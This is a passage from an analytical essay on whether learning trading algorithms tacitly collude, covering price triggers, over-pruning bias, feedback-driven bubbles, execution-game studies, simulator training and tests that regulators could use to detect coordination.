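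Anyone who treats the price as the asset's value will be wrong in both markets, but in different ways. After good news, the cautious speculators leave the price too low until the asset expires. The planning speculators make it too high for a while, so the error changes over time. Part of the price then also reflects the followers' orders, which repeat the last round's price change and contain no new information about the asset.

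The first paper's measure of price informativeness would not detect this, because it treats all variation in the speculators' orders as information. In round 1 of the example, the cartel buys 429 shares, compared with 167 under competition. With the same amount of noise trading, the measure would be more than six times as high for the cartel, even though the cartel's price is further from the asset's value. In round 2, the speculators sell in response to good news.

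Fragility is a better measure of the damage. *Fragility of Financial Markets* (Goldstein, Huang and Yang, 2025) defines it as an amplified reaction of prices to underlying shocks. In the example, news worth $10 moves the price by as much as $12.50 if the speculators compete and $15.71 if they form a cartel. The squared price changes over the three rounds, a rough measure of volatility, add up to 143 under competition and 239 under the cartel.

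This kind of coordination may be easier to detect from prices alone because it leaves a pattern over time. Cautious trading makes each price move smaller, but an outsider who doesn't know the asset's value can't tell whether a small move reflects caution or minor news. A bubble makes the price rise and then fall back. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated trading, argues that a regulator needs a statistic that captures patterns over time. Its example is the variance-ratio test, which compares price changes over long and short intervals. Over the three rounds, the price rises by a net 10. The square of that is 100, less than half of 239, the sum of the squared individual changes. If price changes were independent, the two figures would be equal on average.

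### How much depends on the followers

The scheme in the example earns nothing without followers, because buying pushes the price above the asset's value and nobody then buys the shares at a higher price. How strongly followers respond also determines whether a cartel makes the bubble larger or smaller.

| Shares followers buy per dollar of price rise | Peak price, no speculators | Peak price, competition | Peak price, cartel |
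|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112.00 | 110.85 | 111.56 |
| 50 | 115.00 | 112.50 | 115.71 |
| 80 | 118.00 | 115.13 | 131.05 |

When the followers respond weakly, even a cartel lowers the peak, because it earns more by selling into their demand than by increasing it. The cartel raises the peak only if the followers buy more than about 41 shares per dollar. At 80 shares per dollar, it makes the overshoot more than twice as large as it would be without speculators. Dou and his co-authors state their result for strong feedback trading, and that condition also makes sense in this much simpler market.

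The damping effect of competition depends on other assumptions. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann published a model in which competing speculators make bubbles larger even though each is too small to move the price. If followers buy half as many shares as other investors sell for each dollar the price rises, news worth 10 dollars moves the price by 20. The speculators in this model replace other investors one for one, so they add nothing to the market's capacity to sell at the peak, whereas those in the three-round example add capacity and use it. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalises the 1990 model and includes a case in which rational speculation stabilises the price. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives the destabilising result for learning agents, and its outcomes depend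 on where learning starts and can tip from one equilibrium to another. Strong followers can therefore destabilise the price even if the speculators never learn to collude.

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms raise fewer doubts about external validity than experiments on people, because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is a fair point about the speculators, but it doesn't apply to the followers. The bubble depends on the followers, and the experimenters have to assume how they behave.

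Some of the followers could be AI traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) examines the written reasoning of AI traders trained on human text and finds that they deliberately switch to chasing momentum during bubbles and reason about fundamental value at other times. Prompts designed to correct the momentum chasing made the bubbles significantly smaller.

Followers might also learn from their losses. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market. Traders with no experience of bubbles behaved like short-term momentum traders, while experienced ones traded on value. If real followers learn the same way, each bubble leaves fewer followers for the next one, and the speculators lose both the profit from future bubbles and the threat that keeps them coordinated.

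## Results from other learning traders, and the distance to real markets

The same three researchers simulated both the cautious speculators and the speculators who create bubbles, and they chose the learning rule, the starting tables and the permitted orders. Other researchers have built markets with different algorithms and rules, and their results give more support to price triggers than to biased learning.

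### A hundred traders without memory

Kyle (1989) modeled a market in which traders can buy information and take into account that their own orders move the price. He concluded that prices reveal less in such a market than they would if every trader ignored this effect. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, tested this conclusion with traders who learn by trial and error.

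The simulated market is simpler than Kyle's. In every period, 100 traders bid for 1,000 shares. Each share's payoff starts at 30 and typically changes by about 1% per period. A trader can pay a fixed cost to learn the next payoff exactly, or it can estimate the payoff from past growth. It also chooses to bid 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its capital. No trader pays more than its estimate of the payoff, and below that limit the price is the total money bid divided by 1,000. The traders start with about 500 each, or 50,000 in total. If they all bid everything, the price reaches its limit of about 30, and if they all bid half, it is 25.

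That makes ten strategies, and each trader picks the one with the highest value of

$$\bar R_k + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_k}}$$

where $\bar R_k$ is the average return strategy $k$ has earned so far, $N_k$ is the number of times the trader has tried it, $t$ is the number of periods and $c$ is 0.001. The second term is a bonus for strategies with few trials. Unlike a Q-learning table, this rule has no states. A trader can't make its bid depend on the last price, so price triggers are impossible.

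Pastushkov ran 50 simulations of 2,500 periods at each cost of information and compared them with an earlier version of the market, in which traders always bid everything. When traders could hold back, prices were further from the payoff if information cost between 0 and 0.08 per period, as Kyle had predicted, but closer to it if information cost between 2 and 10.

The reversal occurs because informed traders survive. A cost of 10 is 2% of the average starting capital, while the payoff typically moves by only 1%. At costs of 4 and 6, informed traders disappeared from the market in which everyone bid everything they had. When traders could hold back, the informed ones kept a sizeable share of the wealth, and their bids kept the price near the payoff. This supports the argument that restraint can pay for research, at least when research is expensive, though slight restraint was enough at these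 costs.

Pastushkov calls the traders' behaviour "pseudo-collusion", a term from Cartea and co-authors' (2022) work on learning market makers. It means that traders choose strategies that are bad for themselves but good for the group, without any threat of punishment. To test for it, Pastushkov ran the market for 10,000 periods and picked out the traders who had used one strategy at least 80% of the time in the last 2,000. He then calculated what the other nine strategies would have earned each of them. The last column shows how many of these traders had settled on a strategy that was their own best choice in at least half of those 2,000 periods.

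| Cost of information | Traders who settled (of 100) | Share of these using their best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 30% |
| 0.08 | 55 | 36% |
| 2 | 80 | 57% |
| 6 | 76 | 63% |
| 10 | 73 | 58% |

Pastushkov counts the remaining traders as pseudo-collusive, but they may just be mistaken. The test would also count a trader as pseudo-collusive if it bid too much or bought information it didn't need. The learning rule makes such mistakes likely, because the bonus for a strategy with a single trial is only 0.3 percentage points even after 10,000 periods. If that trial earned a percentage point less than the current favourite's average, the trader won't try the strategy again unless the favourite gets worse. This resembles over-pruning bias, but the test doesn't show that traders mainly discard aggressive strategies.

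The competitive benchmark is also too strict. Pastushkov compares the price with what it would be if everyone bid everything, but selfish traders wouldn't do that. Suppose all 100 traders know the payoff $F$ and have enough capital. A trader who bids $a$ while the others bid $b$ in total earns

$$1000\,F\,\frac{a}{a+b} - a$$

Setting the slope to zero and requiring equal bids gives a price of $0.99F$, so the price is 1% below the payoff even in the non-collusive equilibrium. Pastushkov describes the observed shortfall as small, and ordinary self-interest may explain part of it.

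A result from Cartea and co-authors weakens the claim that pseudo-collusion survives among 100 traders. In their model, five to seven competing market makers were enough to bring prices to the competitive level. The market makers also seemed to coordinate only if they used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time, and Cartea and co-authors concluded that regulators need not worry about such coordination. Pastushkov points out that the markets differ, since the seller in his model accepts any price, while the seller in theirs can refuse to trade.

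Other studies of learning market makers also have mixed results. In Pastushkov's summary, Han (2022) finds that adding market makers doesn't necessarily end their cooperation, and Cont and Xiong (2024) find spreads above the competitive level. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) find that market makers price more competitively when they are more exposed to informed traders. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), who study sellers of goods, find no collusion when algorithms also learn from the profits that other actions would have earned, which supports the same remedy for over-pruning bias.

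### Memory and punishment

A group of papers on trade execution isolates the role of memory. Two traders must each sell 100 shares in ten steps, starting at a price of $10. Neither has private information about the asset's value. Each share sold lowers the price by 0.2 cents for that step and by 0.1 cents permanently. The pair does best if both sell ten shares in every step, but a selfish trader sells faster at the start, before the other's sales lower the price. Informed speculators who share the same news race to trade for a similar reason.

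In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's usual table with a neural network. Each trader saw the time, its own remaining shares and the current price. They trained 20 pairs of traders at each of three noise levels. With almost no noise, most pairs had lower trading costs than competitors would, though higher than a perfect cartel's. With more noise, only about half did. In most of the other pairs, one trader sold faster and saved money at its partner's expense.

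Lillo and Macrì first centred the random orders used in exploration on even selling, which is the cartel's schedule. This could have steered the traders towards cooperation, but the traders ended up near the same schedule when exploration was centred on the competitive one. Lillo and Macrì still don't call the outcome tacit collusion, because they found no direct evidence of punishment. They warn that slower selling also puts private information into the price more slowly.

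In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) changed the traders' information one step at a time. They made both traders sell at the same time and spread exploration evenly over all allowed orders.

- Traders who committed to a full schedule in advance settled at the competitive benchmark.
- Traders who saw the current price stayed close to it. Their networks hardly used the price.
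- A network that gave the price more weight did use it, but most pairs still stayed near the benchmark.
- Traders who saw all earlier prices and their own earlier sales often did better than the benchmark, but never reached the cartel's level, even after six times as much training.

The stakes are small. On shares worth 1,000 dollars, the benchmark schedule costs each trader 13.66 dollars and even selling costs 13.00.

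Part of the effect could come from the reward used in training. As published, it counts the temporary price impact of a trader's own order twice, once in the price the trader receives and once as a separate penalty. If the code follows that formula, selfish traders would sell more slowly than the benchmark, at a cost of about 13.34 dollars. That is halfway from the benchmark to the cartel's level without any coordination, and the traders with memory also ended up between those two levels. Memory may have helped them learn to maximize this distorted reward rather than to cooperate.

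The follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), avoids this problem. It dropped the penalty, used a different learning algorithm and compared the traders with a competitive benchmark in which each trader can react to the other. In all ten pairs, both traders paid less than the benchmark.

They then tested whether the traders punished deviation. They trained a new trader against the pairs' average schedule, and it found a profitable way to deviate. Next, they forced one member of each original pair to make the new trader's first sale. Its partner sold faster over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the deviating trader still had shares to sell. In every pair, whichever trader deviated lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The partner lost almost nothing by punishing, though other responses would have been more profitable.

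Rational traders would find it hard to sustain this arrangement, because the sale has a known end and the traders remember nothing from one sale to the next. Threats near the end aren't credible, so cooperation should fail there first and then at earlier points in the sale. The punishment is probably a habit left over from training, one that makes deviation unprofitable without either trader planning it.

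This is good support for the price trigger among informed speculators, because a different algorithm in a different task also needed to remember prices before it cooperated, and also responded to deviations. However, both studies by Koulouris and Campajola used almost no noise, so they don't show whether biased learning produces caution in noisy markets.

### Pushing prices up without private information

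Learning traders can also distort prices when nobody has private information. In *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a market maker chooses how much purchases raise the price and sales lower it, and a market taker chooses how much to trade. Both own shares of the asset and try to increase the value of their holdings at the current price. Each one's expected gain is the number of shares it holds times the expected price change, so both benefit when the price rises.

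If a purchase raises the price by a fraction $a$, a sale lowers it by a fraction $b$, and purchases occur with probability $\varphi$, the price drifts away from its fundamental path by

$$\mu = \varphi\ln(1+a) + (1-\varphi)\ln(1-b)$$

per period. Suppose that purchases and sales are equally likely, purchases raise the price by 2% and sales lower it by 1%. The drift is then about 0.49% per period, and after 100 periods the asset is typically about 63% overpriced. Foscari and colleagues prove that a simple learning rule, in which both sides keep adjusting their behaviour in the direction that raises their expected gain, can reach such a region in finite time. In their simulations, purchases came to move the price strongly while sales stopped moving it at all.

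The profit exists only on paper. The two sides hold all the cash and shares between them, and neither total changes, so they can't both sell at the high price. Foscari and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and don't expect real prices to rise without limit.

The effect also disappears when every long position has a matching short position, because the two sides' gains from a higher price cancel out. Positions match in this way in options and futures, the contracts that Dou and colleagues have in mind for their cautious speculators. Those contracts also pay their true value at the end of the period, so an inflated price would not help a buyer. The overpricing mechanism therefore can't explain the speculators' profits, though it could affect ordinary shares.

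Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) find that a single Q-learning trader among rational investors can raise those investors' average utility. This doesn't contradict the results on groups of learners, because a single learner has no other learner to coordinate with. Utility also differs from trading profit because it can account for the risk investors bear.

### How long training would take

In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, a session took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. The US stock market is open for about 5.9 million seconds a year, so at one decision per second the speculators would need between 3 and 8,500 years. Even in 3 years, firms would enter and leave, and the noise level would change.

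Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their algorithms in simulators before using them, which answers the objection about time. A session in their experiments takes about 2.4 hours on average on one processor core. Newer algorithms also learn from fewer decisions. Lillo and Macrì trained their traders on 5,000 sales of ten steps each, or 50,000 decisions, which would take about two trading days at one decision per second. But selling a large position in a real market can take a whole day, and 5,000 trading days are about 20 years, so these traders would need a simulator too.

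What a speculator learns then depends on the rival in its simulator. The table shows what happens when two firms train their algorithms separately but in the same way, and the algorithms then trade in the same market. It assumes the baseline price impact of 0.002, an asset worth 1 above average, and no limit on order size.

| Rival in the simulator | Order each algorithm learns | Profit each earns when they meet |
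|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 |
| Orders 146 units and never reacts | 177 | 51.7 |
| Orders 167 units and never reacts | 167 | 55.6 |
| Learns at the same time | 146, if a price trigger develops | 60.8, if the triggers match |

If a firm leaves rivals out of its training simulation, its algorithm learns to trade as a monopolist. Two such algorithms trading together push the price to the asset's value and earn nothing. If the firm instead trains its algorithm on records of a cautious market, the algorithm learns to exploit the caution. Retraining on new records doesn't restore the caution. Orders go from 177 to 162 and then 169, getting closer to the competitive level of 167 each time. The algorithm can learn price triggers only if the simulated rival reacts.

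Even then, triggers from different simulators may not match. Suppose firm A's algorithm learned to order 130 units against a copy of itself, and firm B's learned to order 160. In A's simulator, the price moved 0.52 above average, but when the two algorithms meet, it moves 0.58. In the quiet market, that difference is 300 times the standard deviation of the noise. A's algorithm would treat the price as a sign of deviation and trade more aggressively, even though B's algorithm is following the cautious strategy it learned.

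The execution studies suggest that such a mismatch might be rare in some settings and common in others. The ten pairs in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* ended up with very similar schedules, so a trader from one pair could probably work with a trader from another. In most of Lillo and Macrì's runs, one trader became fast and the other slow, so two fast traders from different runs could easily end up competing. The obvious test for informed speculators is to pair traders from different sessions and measure their normalised profit $\Delta$ before they learn anything new.

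Biased learning doesn't require a competitor that reacts. With the bias that leads two speculators to order 146 units in the noisy market, an algorithm trained against a competitor who always orders 167 would order 137. Two algorithms trained this way would reach a $\Delta$ of 0.91 when trading against each other. But simulators make long training practical, and longer training lets a firm lower the forgetting rate, which removes most of the bias. The reply about simulators therefore makes price triggers more plausible and biased learning less so.

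A simulator doesn't have to reproduce the market's noise exactly. Lillo and Macrì trained some pairs of traders with almost no noise and tested them with a lot of it, and did the reverse with others. Most of these pairs still paid less than competing traders would.

### What field studies can show

Algorithms have long traded on information in real markets, and early studies of them were mostly favourable. According to the summary of this research in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Hendershott and co-authors (2011) found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Brogaard and co-authors (2014) found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Aquilina and co-authors (2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, and found that races to trade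 on the same signal were frequent and lasted microseconds.

The races are direct evidence that informed algorithms compete, but they are a poor test of the simulations because the first firm to arrive takes the whole opportunity and a firm that holds back gets nothing. In the simulated market, all orders arrive together and trade at one price. Slower strategies, which trade on research over hours or days, are more like the simulated speculators.

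Taiwan's stock exchange used to work more like the simulation. It collected orders and matched them in batches, every five seconds by 2014, until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Lee and co-authors (2026) found that liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies after the switch. This would fit with continuous trading making restraint harder. But prices should also become more efficient because they can update without waiting for the next batch, so the improvement in efficiency alone doesn't show that restraint became harder.

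None of these findings rules out coordination. They show what happened as algorithms became more common or trading rules changed, but not how prices would have behaved if the same informed firms had competed harder. Prices can become more informative because more firms do research, even if each firm holds back when it trades. The studies from 2011 and 2014 also can't show how today's learning algorithms behave. Lillo and Macrì cite an estimate that algorithms drove about 92% of foreign-exchange trading in 2019, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them used reinforcement learning.

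Once the asset's value is known, an outsider can easily measure how far the price moves towards it. Even in the noisy market, the outsider would need only about 60 periods to tell whether the price moves 58% or 67% of the way. The result is harder to interpret, because an observer who doesn't know how many firms had the information can't tell whether a price stops short because of coordination or just because there are few competitors. For example, two competing speculators move the price 67% of the way, and three who collude at a $\Delta$ of 0.75 move it 62.5%.

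Researchers have found suspicious pricing in financial markets when they had a clearer benchmark. In 1994, Christie and Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The pattern was visible in public quotes and hard to explain by ordinary competition. An informed speculator who orders 146 units instead of 167 produces no such visible pattern.

### Signs that would tell the mechanisms apart

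An investigator with access to a firm's algorithm could learn much more than an outsider. The table shows how a trained algorithm that no longer learns should respond to several changes, and how a risk-averse human trader would. The predictions follow from the mechanisms, and some still need testing.

| Change | Price trigger | Over-pruning bias | Human dislike of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance pushes the last price too far | Larger next order | Same order | Same order, or smaller after a loss |
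| Market noise doubles | Larger orders on average, because false alarms are more common | Same order | Smaller order |
| A rival starts to compete for good | Larger orders for as long as this continues | Same order | Slightly smaller order |
| The firm's capital doubles | Same order | Same order | Probably a larger order |

The test with more noise could be especially useful because a simulator can run it with little compute. With the trigger that Dou and colleagues fitted to the quiet market, chance alone sets it off in 0.24% of periods. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, this rises to about 8%. A risk-averse trader would order less in the same situation.

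To confirm over-pruning bias, the investigator would have to retrain the algorithm on accurate figures for what every order would have earned. A biased algorithm should then trade more. A human trader who dislikes risk should not, and neither should an algorithm that has learned to avoid punishment, provided that the figures include the profit it would lose in later periods.

Without access to the algorithms, an outsider would have to look for price triggers in market data. On the fitted numbers, news usually moves the price 58% of the way to the asset's value, but the first news after a suspicious price should move it about 61% of the way. This difference would be easy to see in the quiet market, but suspicious prices are rare there. The test also requires the asset's value to become known soon after each trade, a condition that contracts close to expiry meet far better than shares do.
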